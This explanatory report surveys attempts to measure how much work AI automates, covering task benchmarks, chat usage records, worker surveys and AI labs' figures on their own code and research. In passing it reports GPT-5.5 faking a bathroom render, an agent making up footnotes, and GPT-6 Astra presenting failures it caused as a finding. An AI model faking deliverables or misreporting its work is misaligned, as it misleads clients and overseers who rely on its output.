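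The center also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order but passed far too many projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom. A judge had to open the 3D file and see how crude the actual 3D model was to notice the fake.

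### Tests built from O*NET tasks

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index cover a few dozen kinds of work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by the research group MIT FutureTech, has a much broader sample. Its March 2026 version covered more than 3,000 O*NET tasks and 17,000 ratings by workers, and the July version covers 6,648 tasks and more than 60,000 ratings. All the tasks passed the study's initial screen for tasks on which a language model could save time.

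The MIT researchers turned each task into one or two written examples and gave each example to five of 41 language models. People with experience of the job then rated the answers from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would judge them. A 7 means the manager could use the answer without edits, an 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Leading models did better, and their success rate on tasks that take people an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

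The success rate was lowest for legal work, at 49.8%, and highest for installation, maintenance and repair, at 69%. Most of the tasks in the study are only partly text-based, and the models answered written questions. A pass on a repair task therefore shows only that AI can do the part that someone can put in writing, which may be a small part of what the worker is paid for.

*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI can operate software. The language model Kimi-k2.5 wrote almost 5,000 workplace scenarios from 130 O*NET tasks in nine occupations. Each scenario has an answer key that lists which software tools to use and what to enter. Kimi-k2.5 then attempted the scenarios, and an AI judge graded the results. Kimi-k2.5 got about 60% of the required tool calls right and averaged 4.08 out of 5 for following the workflow.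 When a simulated user helped, it completed more of the workflow but made more mistakes with individual tools.

These results are weak evidence about the economy as a whole. Somerstep and colleagues chose occupations in which people already use AI a lot, and the available tools covered at most a third of the kinds of software that O*NET lists. Kimi-k2.5 also simulated the tools' responses, so the tests didn't involve real software. A 60% success rate for tool calls doesn't mean that 60% of tasks would succeed, because one wrong call can ruin a task.

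### Why the results differ

| Test | Typical piece of work | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | About seven hours of expert work, with files | At least as good as the expert's | 47.6% (October 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | A whole freelance project | A reasonable client would accept it | 2.5% (October 2025), 41.3% (November 2026) |
| MIT FutureTech | A written request and a short answer | A manager would use it without edits | 60% across 41 models |
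| Open Source Economic Index | A request that needs several software tools | The right tool call | About 60% of calls |

The success rate depends heavily on the pass mark. In the MIT study, raising the pass mark from "usable" to "better than an average worker" cut the success rate from 60% to 27% for the same answers. Requiring AI to get everything right can cut it much further. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a test in which AI has to find what it needs in thousands of emails, transcripts and other files. Fable 5 met more of the grading criteria than any other model, but met all of them on only 3% of tasks.

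The size of the unit may also matter. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks, and the client rejects it if any of them contains a mistake. An AI that does each task correctly 69% of the time will complete about 2.4% of projects, and one that does each task correctly 91.5% of the time will complete 41%. The large rise on the Remote Labor Index could therefore reflect a smaller improvement on individual tasks.

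However, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates in the index were flat or rose slightly with the time a project took people. In the MIT study, making a task ten times as long lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. If long chains of tasks were the main problem, AI should fail much more often on longer work than these results show.

Differences in the kind of work probably explain more of the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues say that GDPval concentrates on activities that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web, while their own index includes a lot of design, video and audio. Somerstep and colleagues partly attribute the gap to both teams' use of custom tasks, and argue that using O*NET tasks removes this ambiguity. But an O*NET task is a single sentence, so Kimi-k2.5 still had to choose examples by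 inventing a request for each scenario.

Some researchers choose test tasks because they are hard. The College Fix reports that every AI agent tested, including Fable 5, scored 0% on the hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam, which has more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations. On GDPx, a test of fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, the best model scored 12% at its launch in November 2026. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, argue that it is a mistake to choose tasks by share of GDP or from O*NET, because the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few fields where the best models are worth their price. Choosing tasks this way may be good for tracking the leading models or deciding which AI company to invest in, but it can't produce an automation share, because nobody knows what fraction of all work those tasks represent.

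Even tests of similar professions can give different results. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the top model passes 75.5% of a set of multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting, in which AI uses ordinary office software. AA-Briefcase also covers office work that takes people a long time, but its tasks require finding the relevant facts in far more material, and its 3% figure counts only perfect results. It also tested an older model, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

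### Work that comes without a brief

Epoch AI argues more generally that tests like GDPval use "clean", close-ended work because researchers need tasks they can grade quickly and repeatedly, while real jobs are full of fuzzy tasks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* points out that AI matched the experts on GDPval within months, yet its effects on the economy remained muted.

A few months is very little time for firms to reorganize, which weakens that argument. Patwardhan and colleagues had already noted that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread. They built GDPval to measure what AI can do before people adopt it, so they would expect high scores and small economic effects at first.

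Epoch AI's tests on its own work are better evidence. In February 2026 its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand three of his tasks to AI agents. One was moving a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack and Epoch AI's website, which takes Ho about two hours. The most successful agent copied the main text into Substack but made up the footnotes.

Epoch AI ran a larger test in October, giving six models 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI sets for its employees, but that their work on every task would still have needed revision or been rejected. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying so little room to respond that 22%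 of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 came closest, with an average score of 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. But on one task, analyzing a data center, two Claude models reached the level Epoch AI expects of a contractor.

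AI failed all 11 tasks in October, but that doesn't show that it can do none of Epoch AI's work. Even if the tasks had been a random sample of that work, failing all of them would be consistent with AI being able to do almost a quarter of it. The sample wasn't random, because Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing such tasks, the pass rate on its tests could stay near zero however much of the work AI does. A baseline that moves every year has the same problem.

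The larger studies largely accept the criticism about context. Patwardhan and colleagues list it among GDPval's limitations and found that models did worse when the instructions left things out. They say they are working on versions that require more back-and-forth. The MIT researchers required every example to be self-contained, but kept only those that experienced workers considered realistic and representative. This screening only partly answers the criticism, because a request can be realistic even if the hard part of the actual job is finding out what to request.

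Mazeika and colleagues have a stronger case that their test resembles real work, because the freelancers supplied the original briefs and files, and the projects took about as long as jobs in a random sample from Upwork. The format also matches freelance work, in which clients send a brief and expect a finished product. But most workers are employees, who get much of their work from meetings they only half remember and from colleagues who assume they know the background.

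### From 41.3% to a share of US pay

The Remote Labor Index is the best starting point for estimating an economy-wide share, because its pass mark is close to replacement and its latest score is recent. The calculation is:

share of US pay = pass rate × adjustment for untested work × relative price of passed projects × self-contained fraction × computer work's share of pay

The pass rate is 41.3%. The simplest assumption is that AI does equally well on the kinds of computer work that the index leaves out, so the adjustment for untested work is 1. The relative price is also 1 if the projects AI passes cost as much as the average project.

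The self-contained fraction is the share of people's computer work that comes with instructions and files as complete as those in a freelance brief. The calculation counts none of the rest as automated. Nobody has measured this fraction, so the calculation uses a guess of one half.

Computer work's share of pay is easier to estimate. Chopra and colleagues' figures imply that US wages total about $10 trillion a year, so GDPval's 44 occupations earn about 30% of the total. Other occupations also include computer work, but some of the work in the 44 isn't digital. One third is a reasonable guess. The result is:

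41.3% × 1 × 1 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 6.9%

The table shows how the result changes when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Value used | Alternative | Share of US pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 41.3% | 35% to 47%, the margin of error for 240 projects | 5.8% to 7.8% |
| Adjustment for untested work | 1 | 0.75 to 1.25 | 5.2% to 8.6% |
| Relative price of passed projects | 1 | 0.5 | 3.4% |
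| Self-contained fraction | One half | One quarter to all | 3.4% to 13.8% |
| Computer work's share of pay | One third | One quarter to one half | 5.2% to 10.3% |

The share is 0.8% if every assumption takes its lowest value and 29% if every assumption takes its highest. The test score contributes little to this range. Most of it comes from uncertainty about the fraction of work that is self-contained, which a larger set of freelance projects would not reduce. To narrow that uncertainty, researchers would have to follow employees and record how much of their work arrives ready to do.

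Differences in price would be easy to account for. Half of the projects cost $200 or less but the average is $633, so a few expensive projects account for much of the money. Mazeika and colleagues define "dollars earned" as the total price of the projects AI passes. Dividing that by the total cost of all the projects, roughly $144,000, would give a pass rate weighted by price.

The calculation also assumes that AI does no physical work, that its half-finished work is worth nothing, and that other AI systems can't do any of the projects Fable 5.2 fails. All three assumptions make the share too low. But the calculation also ignores the cost of using AI. If a client spent Fable 5's full $150 budget on every attempt, each acceptable project would cost about $950 at a pass rate of 15.8%, more than the average freelancer charged. At 41.3% it would cost about $363, still more than the price of a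 typical project. Many attempts presumably cost less than the maximum, but the client also has to pay someone to check which ones succeeded.

The growth of the share is easier to estimate than its level. If the other four factors stay the same, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% multiplies the share by about 16, whatever their values are. But the factors may change. AI companies can train their models much more easily on tasks with a brief and a clear standard than on other work, so AI may be improving faster on freelance projects than on the rest of people's jobs.

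## Inferring the share from records of AI use

Tests measure how well AI does tasks that researchers picked, but AI companies also have records of the tasks people choose to use AI for. Researchers can match these records to a list of tasks to estimate how much of the economy's work people use AI for.

### From a conversation to a task

The best-known effort is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. The first report, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), sampled one million conversations from free and individual paid accounts during a week in December 2024. The sample excluded business customers.

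Claude sorted the conversations, first identifying those that might involve an occupational task. O*NET's task list is too long for the model to process at once, so Handa and colleagues arranged it as a tree, with 12 broad groups at the top, 474 narrower ones below them and 19,530 tasks at the bottom. For each remaining conversation, Claude picked a broad group, then a narrower one, then a single task. Handa and colleagues dropped any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five users.

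Claude also assigned each conversation to one of five patterns. Two count as automation, in which the user hands over a task with little discussion or keeps pasting in error messages until the result works. The other three count as augmentation, in which the user refines the work with Claude, learns something from Claude, or asks it to check finished work. Automation made up 43% of the conversations and augmentation 57%.

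Handa and colleagues checked 150 conversations by hand for each type of label and found the O*NET task acceptable in 86% of cases and the pattern correct in 91%. But a correct label can still be misleading. About 23% of the conversations that passed the first screen had nothing to do with the user's work. Someone planning their own meals counts towards dietitians' tasks, and a student who has Claude do their geometry homework counts as automation. Someone who rewrites Claude's draft after closing the chat looks the same in the records as someone who sends it unchanged.

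### From task coverage to "observed exposure"

In the 2025 report, 36% of occupations had some AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, 11% in at least half and 4% in at least three quarters. Physical therapists barely reached a quarter. People asked Claude about research and patient education, but not about hands-on treatment.

These shares count a task as using AI once its use passes a threshold, so they depend on where that threshold is set. A task counts if it accounts for fifteen conversations in a million, even if millions of people do it every day. When Somerstep and colleagues repeated the analysis with public ChatGPT logs, only 0.4% of occupations had AI use in three quarters of their tasks, a tenth of Anthropic's figure. They used a different cutoff and matching method, so the gap doesn't show that people use ChatGPT for a narrower range of work.

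In *Economic primitives*, its January 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) raised the 36% to 49%. The new figure combines several reports, so a task that passed the cutoff in any of them counts as covered, and adding more reports can only raise the total. Anthropic also introduced a stricter measure, which it calls effective AI coverage:

effective coverage = sum over covered tasks of (share of working time × Claude's success rate)

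Claude covers only two of data entry workers' nine tasks, but their effective coverage is near the top because one of those two, reading documents and entering the data, takes up most of their day. Claude covers half of microbiologists' tasks, but not the laboratory work that takes the most time, so their effective coverage is lower than their task coverage.

The success rates are probably too high, because Claude judged its own success, which averaged 67% in chats, and people tend to bring it tasks they expect it to manage. The people asking also may not work in the occupation. Radiologists score high because Claude did well at interpreting medical images and writing reports on them, but some of those requests may have come from students or worried patients.

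Anthropic proposed another measure, "observed exposure", in *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026). A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as one that a language model could speed up, and if enough people use Claude for it at work. Automated use gets full weight and augmentation gets half. Anthropic then averages the task scores in each occupation, weighted by the time each task takes. Computer programmers score highest, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, score zero.

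For computing and mathematical occupations as a group, observed exposure is 33%, compared with 94% under Eloundou and colleagues' ratings. Anthropic treats the gap as room for growth, but some of it comes from the scoring. Work done alongside Claude counts for half as much as work delegated to it, so if people used Claude for every computing task but always worked alongside it, the score would be only 50%. The half weight is a convention, since nobody has shown that working with Claude replaces half as much labor as delegating to it. The measure also excludes tasks that the 2023 raters thought a language model couldn't speed up, although such tasks made up about 3% of Claude use.

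### Conversations, hours and pay

A share of conversations isn't a share of tasks, hours or wages. Suppose the accounts office staff have 50 conversations with a chatbot in a week.

| Task | Conversations | Hours a week | Pay per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 0 | 24 (60%) | $480 (40%) |
| Answering suppliers' questions | 40 (80%) | 6 (15%) | $120 (10%) |
| Preparing the monthly accounts | 8 (16%) | 5 (12.5%) | $200 (17%) |
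| Negotiating contracts in person | 2 (4%) | 5 (12.5%) | $400 (33%) |

Answering suppliers accounts for 80% of the conversations but only 15% of the hours and 10% of the pay. People use AI for three of the four tasks, so task coverage is 75%. Those three tasks account for 40% of the hours and 60% of the pay. If each conversation saves three minutes, AI saves two and a half hours, or about 6% of the week.

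None of the four tasks is automated. The clerk still answers the suppliers, and the manager who asked for advice before a negotiation still has to negotiate. Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem with teachers. Claude may handle a conversation that matches the task of giving a lecture, but the teacher may still spend as much time lecturing.

### Asking workers

Surveys avoid some of these problems because they start with the worker. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, used a nationally representative online survey of Americans, with four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They asked for each person's occupation and showed them its ten most important activities according to O*NET. People selected the ones they regularly did, and then the ones for which they used generative AI. For each activity, this gives:

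adoption rate = workers who use generative AI for it / workers who do it

Bick and colleagues describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". People use AI in many occupations and for many activities, but for most activities, fewer than half of the workers who do them use AI. Coverage measures don't show how many workers use AI for a task. If 30 of every 100 accountants used AI for each of their tasks, coverage measured from chat records could be 100%, while the adoption rate would be 30%.

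The survey also gives reason to doubt how companies classify chats. Bick and colleagues compared their results with data from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. They think much of the disagreement arises because a classifier is given the text of a chat but usually not the user's occupation. When a lawyer asks for help revising a contract, the matching O*NET task is drafting legal documents, but the classifier labels it only as editing. More than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations were labelled "Edit written materials or documents", an activity that O*NET lists only for occupations employing 2.4% of workers. Higher use of ChatGPT in those occupations probably wouldn't explain such a large gap.

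Generic labels also make AI use look more concentrated than it is. The ten most common activities account for 46% to 61% of use in the chat data but 22% in the survey. In Anthropic's January report, the ten most common tasks account for only 24% of use in its chats, presumably because the report counts O*NET's narrower task statements instead of activities.

The survey covers only ten activities per occupation, and it records whether people use AI for them, not how much of the work AI does. Somerstep and colleagues cite evidence that people under-report their AI use in surveys. Some may not realize that software they use every day has AI in it.

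### Business and agent traffic

If the accounts office bought a program that used Claude to check its invoices, AI could take over 24 of its 40 weekly hours and the chat records would not change. Companies build programs like this through an API, which connects their software to the model. Anthropic's first report left out this traffic, but later ones sample it. In November 2025, 74% of API use was for work, compared with 46% of chats. About three quarters of API use was automation, compared with 45% of chats.

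Averaging the two rates doesn't give an overall rate of automation, because Anthropic drew a million records from each source regardless of how much traffic each had. The units also differ. A chat counts once however long it lasts, but each API record is a single request and response, so a program that makes 50 requests to finish one job could appear 50 times.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make counting conversations even less informative, because a session that replaces a day of programming can count as one conversation, the same as a question about a recipe. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. When people write a blog post in Claude's chat or in Cowork, its agent for office work, the median conversation has 13 rounds of exchange. In Claude Code, its programming agent, the median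 session that produces a blog post has one human prompt. In a separate study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

Records from one company also reflect who its customers are. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users for the June report, and roughly 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers. Respondents thought AI could do more of their work than the observed exposure of their occupations implied. Anthropic suggests this is partly because they use AI more than their colleagues do. Claude could also produce only text in the chats that Handa and colleagues studied, so the data would have missed fashion designers who relied on image generators, for example.

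### AI companies' figures for their own work

AI companies can observe their own work more closely than they can observe their customers'. They have published several percentages that seem to conflict.

Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). In its September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic explained that its own models had rated the work, that people still supervised it, and that the share had been under 1% in February. If a task counts only once Claude leads it, a moderate improvement in Claude could add many tasks to the share at once, so the increase doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as useful.

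Claude's share of code is much higher. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. The share was more than 90% in September 2026, according to a securities filing cited by Infobae (*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, October 2026).

Google DeepMind's figure seems far more modest. In October 2026, it reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026). But AI also wrote most of DeepMind's production code.

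| Figure | Denominator | What AI has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 26% (Anthropic, August 2026) | AI research and development work | Lead the work while people supervise |
| More than 80% (Anthropic, May 2026) | Merged code | Write the code, whoever decided what it should do |
| About 12% (Google DeepMind, October 2026) | Code changes | Make the change without a person steering or contributing |

The figures come from two companies, so they don't have to agree, but all three could be true of a single team. Suppose a team does 100 equally large pieces of research work in a week. Forty are code changes, and the other 60 are tasks such as planning experiments and interpreting results. AI writes 90% of the code, but people steer or contribute to 35 of the 40 changes (about 88%). AI leads 16 of the code changes, including the five it makes alone, and ten of the other pieces, so it leads 26% of all the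 work.

A high AI share of code doesn't show that people have handed over much of their old work either. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers were each producing eight times as much code a day, but that the real productivity gain was unclear. If an engineer used to write 100 lines a day, still writes 100, and has AI write another 700, AI's share is 87.5%. A 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, includes a guess that engineers would become less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. A commenter on the blog objects more generally to measuring the "fraction of work done by AIs", since having AI changes what work a company does. For example, researchers may run hundreds of small experiments that nobody would have bothered with before.

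AI's effect on the speed of research provides a rough check. By Kwa's formula, an hours-weighted share of 90% would make research ten times as fast, while 26% would make it about 1.35 times as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR concluded in November that Anthropic had understated the acceleration, and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. Even a doubling would imply a share of only 50%. The 26% figure is therefore a much better guide to how much research AI has taken over than the share of code is, though it may leave out much of the help AI gives with work that people lead.

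DeepMind's own statements also show that the share of work done by AI and the pace of progress need not rise together. In October it reported no significant speed-up, but in late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its own successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Progress may have sped up between the two statements, but both could also be true of the same period if progress would have slowed without AI's help.

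### What usage records can establish

Usage records are a rough guide to adoption, and can overstate or understate it. They are good evidence that people use AI for a certain kind of work, and that they use it far more for programming than for cooking. They can't establish what share of work is automated.

Records from one company miss any use of a competitor's AI. A task that few people do may never reach the cutoff, even if all of them use AI for it. The records can also make adoption look too high, because they include homework and personal questions, and because a few enthusiasts can make a task count as covered. Nobody knows how large these errors are, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

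The minimum number of conversations required to count a task can substantially change a conclusion. In its January report, Anthropic estimated that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth, counting only tasks with at least 200 conversations in its sample of a million. Lowering that minimum to 15 in the same sample would have raised the estimate to about 5 points.

Trends are more reliable than levels if the method stays the same, but it rarely does for long. The share of Claude chats in which people simply handed over a task rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as memory between conversations, encouraged people to collaborate more with Claude. It had also switched to a newer model to classify the chats, though it says such changes usually have modest effects.

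To estimate the share automated, researchers would need to link usage records to employers' data on how workers spend their time. If an accounts office used AI for every invoice but still paid a clerk for 24 hours of checking, the usage records would show complete adoption while the payroll showed no automation.
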